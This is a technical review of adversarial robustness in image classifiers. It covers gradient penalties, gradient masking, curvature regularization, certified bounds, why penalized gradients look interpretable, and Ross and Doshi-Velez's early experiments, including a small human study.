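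| Margin | 2 | 10 |
| ℓ1 norm of the score gradient | 10 | 50 |
| Loss on the original image | 0.127 | 0.000045 |
| ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient | 1.192 | 0.00227 |
| First-order estimate of the loss at ε = 0.2 | 0.365 | 0.0005 |
| True loss at ε = 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| ε at which the label flips | 0.2 | 0.2 |

This effect is called saturation. High confidence has flattened the loss around the image without moving the decision boundary.

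Saturation can also make the penalty diverge from the adversarial training it approximates. At ε = 0.3, multiplying the weights by 5 reduces the first-order estimate from 0.484 to 0.0007, so minimizing the estimate would favor the larger weights, even though the true loss under attack rises from 1.31 to 5.01. Misclassified training images discourage this scaling because larger weights raise both their loss and their gradients, but a network that classifies every training image correctly has no such images. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the exact adversarial loss for logistic regression subtracts the term ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss. The term's effect fades only when the margin is comfortably larger than the reduction the attack can cause.

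Saturation becomes gradient masking when it stops an attack from working. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient, so in exact arithmetic it would still fool the model whose weights are 0.5. But if the original weights were multiplied by 10, the margin would be 20, and single-precision arithmetic would round the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. A program that computes the gradient as (p − 1)w would then return zero for every pixel, and FGSM would fail, as PGD did against the defence with extreme scores.

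An attacker can avoid this by following the difference between class scores instead of the loss. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack used in AutoAttack, proves that rescaling the scores does not change FAB's result. For PGD, Croce and Hein designed an objective that divides the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong-class score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any constant that multiplies all the scores cancels.

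Masking was common among early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking.

A highly nonlinear loss can also mask gradients. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained CIFAR-10 networks adversarially with one or two PGD steps at ε = 8/255. The networks had about 84% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy under a strong attack. With four steps, robust accuracy was 45.9%. After one- or two-step training, the loss surface was so nonlinear that the gradient at an image poorly predicted the loss elsewhere within the perturbation budget. One-step training keeps the loss low at the single point its attack selects, but the loss can remain high at other points in the neighbourhood.

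### Bounds for individual images

Finlay and Oberman derive two lower bounds on the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example. They start with a loss ℓ and a threshold ℓ₀ such that the model is always correct when ℓ is below ℓ₀. For cross-entropy, ℓ₀ can be log 2 ≈ 0.693, because any lower loss means the correct class has a probability above one half.

The L-bound requires a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that the loss never changes by more than L per unit of distance. An adversarial change must then have size at least

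(ℓ₀ − ℓ(x)) / L

The ω-bound uses the gradient at the image itself. The nearest adversarial example is at least ε away if

ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) − ω(ε) ≥ ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the dual norm and ω(ε) is the most by which the loss can exceed its linear approximation within distance ε, for any image. So three things together are sufficient for robustness: a loss well below the threshold, a small gradient and a small ω.

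In the logistic example with weights of 0.1, the gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) is 0.566. The loss can change by at most 10 per unit of ε, so the L-bound is 0.057. Because p(1 − p) is at most ¼, ω(ε) is at most ½ × ¼ × (10ε)² = 12.5ε², and the ω-bound guarantees a distance of 0.170, compared with a true distance of 0.2. With weights of 0.5, the two guarantees fall to 0.014 and 0.047, even though the gradient has almost disappeared. Saturation cannot inflate either bound, because both account for how steep or curved the loss may become away from the image.

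The gap matters as well. One form of defensive distillation, an early defence, divides the network's class scores by a large constant, called the temperature, before the softmax. This shrinks the gradients but also makes the class probabilities nearly equal. Finlay and Oberman point out that the gap then shrinks along with the gradients, so the image gains no protection.

L and ω can be computed exactly only for the simplest networks. Finlay and Oberman estimated them by sampling images and perturbations and extrapolating to the extremes, so the bounds are heuristic. On CIFAR-10 with max-norm attacks, the estimated L-bound was 100% error at every budget, which made it useless. For a network trained with λ = 1, the estimated ω-bound on error at ε = 8/255 was 55.3%, but attacks produced 58.7%.

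### Penalizing curvature and nonlinearity

Two methods add the missing information about curvature to training. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) first measured how adversarial training changes the loss and found that it greatly reduces the curvature. When the loss is nearly linear, one gradient step does almost as much damage as twenty. Before adversarial fine-tuning, a CIFAR-10 network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, at ε = 4/255 but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

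They then modelled the loss around an image as a quadratic function. Let c be the gap ℓ₀ − ℓ(x) and let ν be the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. Within this model, the smallest Euclidean change r* that fools a two-class model satisfies

‖r*‖₂ ≥ (‖g‖₂/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖₂²) − 1)

The right-hand side shrinks as the gradient or the curvature grows. In the logistic example with weights of 0.1, the linear approximation predicts that the label flips at a Euclidean distance of 4.75, the quadratic one predicts 2.34, and the true distance is 2. The quadratic prediction is much closer but still too large, so its bound is not a guarantee for the real classifier. With weights of 0.5, the quadratic prediction is about 35, because saturation shrinks both the gradient and the curvature at the image.

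Their method, curvature regularization (CURE), compares gradients at two points a finite distance apart. Its penalty is

λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖₂²

where z is a unit vector along the signs of the gradient and h is the distance. The method penalizes changes in the gradient and leaves its size alone. Measuring one direction is much cheaper than measuring all of them, and the gradient is a good choice because it tends to point where the loss curves most. The average alignment between the two directions was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The finite distance also makes the method usable with ReLU, as in Finlay and Oberman's penalty.

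After 20 passes through CIFAR-10, CURE raised a wide residual network's accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 8/255 from 0% to 41.4%, while adversarial training reached 45.8%. CURE's accuracy fell only to 41.1% under 100-step PGD, and an attack that did not use the network's gradients was less effective than PGD. Both results are evidence against gradient masking. Qin and colleagues later measured 37.6% accuracy for a published CURE network under a stronger attack.

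Qin and colleagues' own method, the local linearity regularizer (LLR), covers the whole perturbation budget. It uses the largest error that the linear approximation makes anywhere within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = max |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|, for ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An allowed attack δ can change the loss by at most |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). LLR therefore penalizes γ and, with a separate weight, the slope term |δ·∇ℓ(x)| at the perturbation where the linear approximation is worst. In the logistic example with ε = 0.2, γ is 0.328 for weights of 0.1 and 0.693 for weights of 0.5, so it shows the danger even though the gradient vanishes.

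Qin and colleagues also show that penalizing γ alone can be nearly sufficient. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the class scores, so if the scores change steeply with the pixels, the loss usually curves too. Limiting the curvature therefore also limits the slope, although including the slope term worked better on ImageNet.

LLR searches for the worst perturbation by gradient steps, as adversarial training does, but needs fewer of them. With two steps on CIFAR-10, LLR reached 44.5% robust accuracy, while adversarial training failed completely. In a larger comparison under the strongest attack, LLR reached 51.1%, against 48.8% for adversarial training. On 1,000 ImageNet test images at ε = 4/255, LLR with two steps kept 47.0% accuracy, while adversarial training with 30 steps kept 39.7% and took five times as long. At ε = 16/255, both methods kept about 6%, and LLR had much lower clean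 accuracy.

### From a point to a neighbourhood

LLR's inequality holds for every image, but only with the true value of γ. Training estimates γ with a few gradient steps, which may miss the worst perturbation, so the estimate can be too low. A guarantee needs a proven upper bound on the slope or curvature throughout the neighbourhood.

If the curvature of the loss is limited, a small gradient g at the image limits how much a small perturbation can raise the loss. *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) uses a curvature limit to bound the error of the first-order approximation. If the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, a Euclidean perturbation of length r can raise the loss by at most r‖g‖₂ + Kr²/2. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computes curvature limits for deep networks with differentiable activations and turns them into guarantees against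 Euclidean attacks. The method does not cover ordinary ReLU networks, because their gradients jump. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes the limit efficiently enough to penalize it during training. If no layer can increase distances, the curvature limit for the network is the sum of the limits for its layers.

A bound on the slope throughout a region gives a guarantee without a bound on curvature. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) consider a ball of radius R around the image. For each wrong class j, they divide the score margin s_c − s_j, where c is the predicted class, by the largest dual norm of ∇s_c − ∇s_j in the ball. The decision cannot change within a distance equal to the smallest of these ratios or R, whichever is less. For a linear classifier, this distance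 is exact if R is large enough. It is 0.2 for both logistic models, since multiplying the weights by 5 multiplies the margin and the slope equally. Finding the largest slope in the ball is difficult. Hein and Andriushchenko did this for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and they note that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

Designers can instead build a network whose scores have a known Lipschitz constant L everywhere. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, shows that no Euclidean attack smaller than the margin between the top two scores divided by √2 · L can change the prediction. Computing this bound takes one forward pass. The simplest way to estimate L is to multiply the layers' constants, but the product is usually far too large. If the constant of each of 20 layers is overestimated by 20%, the guaranteed distance is 38 times too small.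 Researchers therefore design the layers so that the product stays close to the true value. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used layers that preserve or reduce distances to train certified ImageNet models with one to two billion parameters.

Hein and Andriushchenko argued against relying on a single global Lipschitz constant L. An ideal robust classifier is nearly flat over large regions and changes sharply between them, so the sharp transitions determine L even for images far from any boundary. A local bound can be tighter in the flat regions but takes more computation for each image.

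These guarantees must also hold at the images the model receives in use. On CIFAR-10, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that, as training continued, the average gradient norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images. A small gradient at the training images therefore does not ensure a small gradient at a new image. A bound on the class scores avoids this problem because anyone with the model can compute it for a new image without knowing the label. The bound then guarantees that no attack within the stated distance changes the prediction, though the prediction may be wrong.

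## Theory: why penalized gradients may look more meaningful

A penalty that only shrinks gradients might also make them resemble the objects in a photograph. Bounds on gradient size do not explain this effect, but researchers have proposed several other reasons for it. All of these explanations face a more basic problem, because many saliency maps show the gradients of a classifier's logits (the class scores before the softmax), and the classifier's predictions do not determine those gradients.

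### A term that all the logits can share

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, took an arbitrary function g of the image and added it to every logit sᵢ. The probabilities stay the same, but every logit gradient changes by ∇g:

p̃ᵢ = e^(sᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ + g) = e^g e^(sᵢ) / (e^g Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)) = pᵢ

∇(sᵢ + g) = ∇sᵢ + ∇g

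For example, let g(x) = v·x, where v is the pixel values of a cat photograph multiplied by a large constant. The logit saliency map for every class and every image then shows that cat, even though the classifier's predictions and confidence are unchanged.

Gradients of the loss don't have this problem. The cross-entropy gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, where each weight is that class's probability, minus 1 for the correct class. These weights sum to zero, so ∇g cancels. It also cancels in the gradient of any log-probability and in the gradient of the difference between two logits.

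Small changes to the loss can greatly change its gradient. For example, adding a ripple of 0.001 · sin(10,000 · x₁) changes the loss by at most 0.001, but can change its derivative with respect to pixel x₁ by 10. Srinivas and Fleuret also note that when high confidence makes the loss gradient small, noise left over from training can dominate it. A penalty on the loss gradient discourages steep ripples, at least at the training images. A penalty on the full Jacobian of the logits favours the choice of g for which the logit gradients sum to zero.

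If logit gradients can take any form, it is puzzling that they show any structure in ordinary networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the logits also model the images themselves. If we treat e^(sᵢ(x)) as proportional to the density of class i at x, meaning how common such images are within the class, then the logit gradient points towards more typical images of that class. Adding g changes this implied density without changing any prediction.

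They tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with an 18-layer residual network. One version used score matching, which fits the gradient of a log-density to data. Its objective is half the squared length of that gradient plus a sum of second derivatives, so a gradient penalty corresponds to one of the two terms. To examine the density implied by each network's logits, they started from random inputs, followed the gradient of one logit uphill, and had a separate classifier label the resulting images. The classifier recognized the intended class in 59.5% of images from the ordinary network, 72.8% from the score-matched one, and 80.1% from one with a gradient penalty. For a network trained to make the implied density worse, the figure was 16.4%. The gradient penalty lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%, and score matching lowered it to 72.2%.

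None of the generated images looked realistic, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why the simpler penalty did best. They also found that the penalized network's gradients were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels the ordinary network didn't need. One network's gradients can't show the peculiarities of another, so part of the improvement probably reflects general properties of photographs.

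### The data manifold and the best possible classifier

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and most settings of those values look like static. Photographs are thought to lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. At any photograph, the directions that stay on the surface form its tangent space. A slight change of pose or lighting moves the image along the surface, while pixel noise mostly moves it off. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) found that explanations tended to look more meaningful the closer they lay to the tangent space. They tested this on handwritten characters, CIFAR-10 and two kinds of medical image, and also found that adversarial training moved gradients closer to the tangent space.

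Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, connected this to robustness. They call a model off-manifold robust if noise confined to off-manifold directions changes its output much less than unrestricted noise does. Let f be one output and split its gradient into a part in the tangent space and a part ∇f_off at right angles to it. Small Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each pixel changes f by σ²‖∇f‖₂² in mean square. Keeping only the off-manifold part of the noise leaves σ²‖∇f_off‖₂². The ratio of the two is

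‖∇f_off‖₂² / ‖∇f‖₂²

which is also the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. For small noise, then, off-manifold robustness and a gradient in the tangent space are the same property. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) relies on this account to justify building its explanations on adversarially trained networks. But an equivalence gives no reason why training should produce either property.

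One reason to want the property comes from the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows the exact density of every class and therefore makes the best possible predictions. If the classes are equally common, its gradients are

∇log p(i|x) = ∇log p(x|i) − Σⱼ p(j|x) ∇log p(x|j)

Every density gradient on the right lies in the tangent space, so the left side does too. (Since the densities vanish off the manifold, Srinivas and colleagues define them there through a slightly noisy version of the data.)

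The same formula separates signal from noise within an image. Suppose the background in photographs of cats and dogs is independent of the label. Srinivas and colleagues call the animal the signal and such a background a distractor. The distractor contributes an identical term to each class's density gradient. These terms cancel, just as ∇g cancelled from the loss gradient, so the Bayes-optimal gradient is zero on the background. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize that people find gradients meaningful exactly when they highlight only the signal.

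"Signal" here means anything that predicts the label. If most of the dogs in a dataset stand on grass, the grass is signal, and the best classifier for that data uses it as a shortcut. A dataset may have no distractor. With many varied classes, the background usually carries some information about the label, so even the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier might highlight the whole image.

### Why a uniform penalty has uneven effects

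An unmasked penalty applies equally to slope in every direction, but the model needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart. Slope off the manifold doesn't affect the cross-entropy on the training images, so training can remove it without reducing accuracy.

For example, suppose images have two pixels and the first is always twice as bright as the second, so every image is a multiple of (2, 1). The model computes a linear score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights (2, 1) and (4, −3) both give the image (2, 1) a score of 5, and they also give equal scores to every other image. Their squared lengths are 5 and 25, so an ℓ2 penalty selects (2, 1), which points along the line of images. An attacker can also change the pixels in the direction (1, −2), which leaves that line. One such step changes the score by 10 with the weights (4, −3) but doesn't change it with (2, 1).

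This result holds for linear models in general because an ℓ2 penalty always keeps the weights within the span of the training data. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous proof for deep networks, where changing the slope off the manifold may also force it to change on the manifold.

### Three regimes of robustness

To test the account, they trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 using a gradient-norm penalty, a penalty on the change in output under random noise, randomized smoothing, or adversarial training, each at many strengths. These methods are not fully independent, because for small noise the noise penalty is nearly a rescaled Jacobian penalty. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space using an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, then perturbed test images by a fixed distance along or away from that space.

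They describe three regimes:

- Weak robustness: with little or no regularization, the networks are accurate but respond more to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. Their gradients look noisy.
- Bayes-aligned robustness: a stronger penalty reduces the response to off-manifold changes, while the response to on-manifold changes stays roughly constant. The networks remain accurate, and their gradients look most meaningful.
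- Excessive robustness: a still stronger penalty also suppresses the on-manifold response. Accuracy falls steeply and the gradients become less meaningful again.

Srinivas and colleagues measured how meaningful the gradients looked by comparing them with the gradient of the log-density of images, which they estimated with a diffusion model. They scored visual similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations of an image network. On CIFAR-10, across ten random seeds, similarity rose with regularization, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. Adversarially trained networks showed the same pattern on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. On full-size ImageNet, where the tests did not extend to excessive robustness, similarity only rose. The rise and fall is evidence that explanations improve with robustness only up to a point.

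The evidence that gradients lie in the tangent space is less direct than it seems. If on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations of the same size changed the output equally, the squared gradient would be spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, and 96% of it would lie outside the 128-dimensional tangent space. For half of it to lie inside, an on-manifold perturbation would have to change the output about 4.8 times as much as an off-manifold one of the same size.

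The similarity measure also uses gradients of logits, whereas the Bayes-optimal argument concerns log-probabilities, from which any term shared by all the logits cancels. The main CIFAR-10 results used the sum of the gradients of all ten logits. Predictions depend only on differences between logits, so this sum could take any value without changing the predictions. Using one class's logit gave the same qualitative result, but that gradient also includes the shared term. Some of the measured similarity may therefore come from an implied density of images, as Srinivas and Fleuret proposed, rather than from the features that separate the classes.

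Another experiment tested the distinction between signal and distractor. Each image contained an MNIST digit with a letter A placed at random above or below it. The A appeared in every image, so it carried no information about the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the A than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network. The experiment did not include a network trained with a gradient penalty.

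### Distance to the boundary and resemblance to the image

An earlier explanation does without manifolds. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, defined the alignment between an image x and the gradient of its predicted class's logit s as

α(x) = |x·∇s| / ‖∇s‖₂

This is the image's length multiplied by the absolute cosine of the angle between the image and the gradient. For a linear two-class model without a bias, it equals the Euclidean distance from the image to the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, the boundary is 2.24 away from the image (2, 1) if the weights are also (2, 1), but only 1 away if the weights are (4, −3). Moving the boundary further from a given image therefore requires the gradient to look more like the image.

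A ReLU network without biases behaves similarly, because doubling the pixel values doubles every logit. If the logits stay linear as far as the boundary, the distance equals the alignment computed from the difference between the top logit and its closest rival. Biases weaken the connection. The distance estimated from the linear approximation is then at most

α† + |β| / ‖g‖₂

where g is the gradient of that logit difference, α† is its alignment with the image, and β is the biases' contribution to the difference. This is only an upper bound, so high alignment does not guarantee a distant boundary.

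Etmann and colleagues tested the connection on networks trained with double backpropagation. They trained 16 networks on MNIST and fine-tuned a series of 50-layer residual networks on ImageNet, with λ between 10⁴ and 10⁷. On ImageNet, the median alignment rose with the median distance to the boundary. On MNIST it rose at first, then levelled off once the median distance reached about 2.4.

Within any single ImageNet network, however, they saw no correlation between an image's alignment and its distance to the boundary, which they attribute to nonlinearity. As the penalty grew, the alignment term rose from less than 55% of the upper bound to almost 85%, which suggests that the networks were becoming more like the linear model. So the theory describes how the average changes with the penalty, but does not show that a clear saliency map for a particular photograph means that photograph is hard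 to attack.

Resemblance to the image is also a limited standard for an explanation. A gradient that copied the whole photograph would have the highest possible alignment but would not single out any part of it. Alignment ignores the sign of the product x·∇s, which on ImageNet was negative about as often as positive, so a high value could also mean that the gradient resembled a photographic negative. On MNIST, the black background has value 0 and adds nothing to the product, even if the network relies on the absence of ink there.

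The choice of penalty norm affects which gradient maps training favours. In the two-pixel example, the weights (2.5, 0) give every image the same score as (2, 1) does. Their ℓ1 norm is 2.5 rather than 3, so they incur a smaller ℓ1 penalty. A max-norm attacker needs a budget of 2 to reduce the score from 5 to 0, compared with 1.67 for (2, 1). The model is therefore more robust to this attacker, but its gradient is sparser and less like the image.

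Lunk and colleagues prove a more general result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their objective is identical to adversarial training if the loss is the absolute error. As the data and the network grow and the max-norm budget shrinks to zero, the trained networks approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among such classifiers, training selects one that minimizes the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity, which favours sparse saliency maps.

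The theorem assumes that images can occur everywhere in a region of pixel space. That leaves no off-manifold directions, so this explanation and that of Srinivas and colleagues make incompatible assumptions about the data. The selection also matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest expected loss. Under the theorem's assumptions, cross-entropy has at most one minimizer, so there is nothing to select. The result is therefore less relevant to networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss, than to those trained with absolute error.

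### Meaningful gradients without adversarial training

Etmann and colleagues' networks and the gradient-penalized ones above show that clearer gradients do not require training on attacks. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) provide further evidence in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* They use randomized smoothing, which classifies an image by averaging a network's outputs over many noisy copies of it. The average changes slowly with the pixels, so one can guarantee that no attack of small enough Euclidean size changes the prediction.

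They used a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet images with added Gaussian noise, and smoothed it with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Starting from a photograph, they took 300 gradient steps to raise the logit of a chosen class, averaging the gradient over 20 noisy copies at each step. They stayed within a Euclidean distance of 40 of the original, which is enough to change each value in the image by about a tenth of the brightness range. The results visibly resembled the chosen class, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produced what looked like noise. More smoothing tended to produce one coherent object, and less smoothing produced scattered features.

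Kaur and colleagues judged image quality by eye rather than measuring it. They also found that training the base network adversarially left image quality about the same, even though earlier work had shown that this greatly improves guaranteed robustness. Visual quality therefore need not improve as robustness does. Raising the logit gave more convincing images than lowering the cross-entropy, which fits the idea that the term shared by all the logits contains information about what images look like.

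### Confident predictions far from real images

These experiments mostly examine gradients at or near real photographs. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied which other inputs networks classify confidently. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs it assigns to that class with probability above 90%. To sample this set, they start from random pixel values and follow the gradient of the class's log-probability until the probability passes 90%.

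They measured the dimension of each set by the participation ratio, (Σλₖ)² / Σλₖ², where the λₖ are the variances of the samples along their principal directions. If n directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is n. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, higher robust accuracy went with a lower dimension:

| | Approximate dimension, out of 3,072 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3,060 |
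| Most robust networks | 250 |
| Real photographs of one class | 10 |

They then took the principal directions that account for 90% of the variance in real photographs and the same number of leading directions from the network's samples, and averaged the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. This average rose slightly with robustness, but it stayed close to the value for random directions even for the most robust networks.

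The samples usually looked like noise, and did so for every class in a network with 43.2% robust accuracy. A network with 71.1% robust accuracy produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer, the classes for which its perceptual manifolds had the lowest dimensions (80 to 140). Salvatore and colleagues call these recognizable images "sparks of alignment".

The near-chance score is compatible with the evidence on saliency maps because the two measure different things. A saliency map shows the direction in which the output changes fastest at one image. The principal directions are those along which many confidently classified samples vary most. For a linear classifier, following the gradient brings all the samples to about the same score, so they vary very little along the gradient but keep their initial noise in every other direction. In the two-pixel example with weights (2, 1), the gradient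 points exactly along the real images, but the samples would spread out along (1, −2), at right angles to them.

The result does undermine the broader claim that robust networks recognize objects by the same features as people. Off-manifold robustness is a local property, and a penalty computed at the training images may have little effect far from them. A network can have a sensible-looking gradient at a photograph of a cat and still classify static as a cat with 90% confidence. Kaur and colleagues obtained recognizable images more easily, perhaps partly because they started with photographs or with random images fitted to the class, and continued for 300 steps. The robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested came from adversarial training and its variants, so their results are only indirect evidence about gradient penalties.

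## Early experiments on small images and a study with human subjects

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested both parts of their hypothesis on networks trained with an unmasked penalty. The penalty helped much more against attacks prepared on other networks than against attacks aimed at the penalized network itself. The images that fooled the penalized network were also more likely to fool people. Later work supported some of these findings but overturned the paper's comparison with adversarial training.

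### Four training methods and three attacks

The experiments used three sets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers from Google Street View (SVHN), and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). Every network had the same design, with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters followed by a layer of 1,024 units. Only the training differed:

- Normal training minimized the cross-entropy alone.
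- Gradient-penalized training added the squared ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient. The chosen λ kept at least 97% of normal validation accuracy.
- Adversarial training averaged the loss on each image with the loss on its FGSM version at ε = 0.3.
- Defensive distillation trained one network and then trained a second on the first one's output probabilities. Both divided their class scores by a temperature of 50 during training but not in use.

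Adversarial training was slower than the penalty, taking about three times as long per batch as normal training.

One of the three attacks was FGSM. Another, the targeted gradient sign method (TGSM), picks a wrong class and lowers the loss for that label:

z = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL_target)

The target was often the next digit, so the attack altered a 3 to make the network classify it as a 4. An attacker can also repeat the step many times. The third attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), changes only a few pixels. It searches for single pixels or pairs that, when changed, raise the target's probability and lower the probabilities of the other classes. It continues until the network predicts the target or the changes reach a limit.

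### Transferred and direct attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez used FGSM and TGSM to prepare altered images against each of the four networks, then tested all four networks on them. On all three datasets, the penalized network resisted images prepared against the other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better up to ε = 0.3, and the penalty generally did better beyond that.

The advantage at large budgets is weak evidence, because the adversarial training used a budget of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues found that even a PGD-trained MNIST network loses accuracy sharply just past its training budget. They also point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey, so high accuracy at such budgets can only mean that the attack was weak.

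The penalized network seemed vulnerable to direct attacks. According to Ross's thesis, its accuracy generally fell more slowly than the normal network's as ε grew, but faster than the adversarially trained network's. Images prepared against the penalized network also fooled all the other networks equally well.

On SVHN, Ross and Doshi-Velez combined the penalty with adversarial training. The combined network was the most robust to direct attacks and to adversarial images transferred from a normal network, but no network, including the combined one, withstood those transferred from a penalized network. The two defences seemed to have different weaknesses. On MNIST, the images that fooled the adversarially trained network when it was attacked at ε = 0.4 overlapped relatively little with those that fooled the penalized network.

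The distilled network showed gradient masking. On MNIST and notMNIST its loss gradients had rounded to zero, so FGSM returned the original images unchanged and appeared to fail. Adversarial images made against other networks were at least as effective against it as against the normal network. TGSM revealed the problem directly, because high confidence does not shrink the gradient of the targeted loss, which with two classes is proportional to the probability of the correct class.

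In the penalized network, the gradients of the two losses were of similar size, which suggests that high confidence alone had not made the loss gradient small. Ross also argues against masking on the grounds that uninformative gradients lead an attacker to images that fool no network, whereas the penalized network's gradients led to images that fooled every network. On this account, the penalty made the gradients smaller but more informative, so an attacker needed a larger change to succeed.

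The thesis also extended the experiments to colour photographs, with a 16-layer network on CIFAR-10. An ℓ1 penalty tended to protect better than an ℓ2 penalty against FGSM with a budget of two brightness levels. The ℓ1 penalty did not make the gradients significantly sparser, although it favours sparsity in theory.

### How evaluation standards changed

All of these accuracy figures come from single-step gradient attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (February 2018) showed how misleading such tests can be. Of the seven defences that it found to rely on masking, its attacks defeated six completely and one partially. One of the six switched off neurons at random, and its designers had tested it with only a single step. An attack that took many steps, averaging the gradient over ten random draws at each, reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

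The paper lists behaviour that should make a researcher suspect masking:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with an unlimited budget sometimes fails.
- Random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient-based attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The distilled network in the 2018 experiments fits this list, since transferred adversarial images fooled it where direct FGSM failed. Direct attacks on the penalized network were more successful than transferred ones, so its gradients were probably not masked, although a network with unmasked gradients can still be easy to attack.

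The paper also recommends that researchers state what the attacker knows, make claims specific enough to test, and evaluate each defence with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs after seeing the finished defence. It argues that a realistic attacker knows at least the network's design and training algorithm and can query the network. Such an attacker could train a separate penalized network and transfer images from it. No network withstood this attack on SVHN, so the penalty's resistance to transferred images depended on the attacker not using the same penalty.

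The penalty looked less effective under iterative attacks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, retested it on MNIST with repeated gradient steps and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which targets the gap between the correct class's score and the highest wrong one. The penalized network held up at ε = 0.1, but its accuracy dropped quickly at 0.2 and 0.3. A very similar MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under their strongest attack.

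Ross and Doshi-Velez concluded that the penalty increased robustness at least as much as adversarial training. However, they compared it with one-step adversarial training, which is much weaker than the PGD version. Mądry and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained on FGSM images with large perturbation budgets had no robustness to PGD. One way this can happen, described in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), is that training weakens the attack instead of making the network robust. Even undefended networks could easily classify the one-step images prepared against such networks.

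Mądry and colleagues blamed a different problem, label leaking, in which the network learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation. Ross and Doshi-Velez guarded against this by computing the attack from the network's predicted label instead of the true label. This does not prevent training from weakening the attack.

### The study with 11 people

Ross and Doshi-Velez did not rely on accuracy for JSMA and repeated TGSM, because these attacks sometimes changed what the image showed. If an attack turns a 0 into a convincing 6, a network that answers 6 has arguably made no mistake, but the answer still lowers its accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) later reported the same problem on CIFAR-10, where images from common attacks also fooled people.

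They therefore ran a pilot study in which 11 people each labelled 30 images, either MNIST digits altered by JSMA or SVHN digits altered by repeated TGSM. Each image came from an attack that had made the normal, distilled or penalized network predict the target label. Without seeing the original label, participants entered what they thought were the two most plausible predictions for a reasonable classifier, or "N/A" if no label seemed plausible. The penalized network used the certainty penalty instead of the loss-gradient penalty, and all the networks trained for only four passes through the data.

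| Share of answers | Normal network | Distilled network | Penalized network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target was first choice | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
| MNIST: "reasonable" mistake | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| SVHN: target was first choice | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| SVHN: "reasonable" mistake | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant gave the target as either choice or entered "N/A".

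These percentages come from only about 330 answers (eleven people with 30 images each), or roughly 55 for each network and dataset. The first-choice figures on MNIST match 9 answers out of 55 for the penalized network and 1 out of 50 for the normal one. On SVHN they match 25 out of 54 and 24 out of 60, respectively, which is almost no difference.

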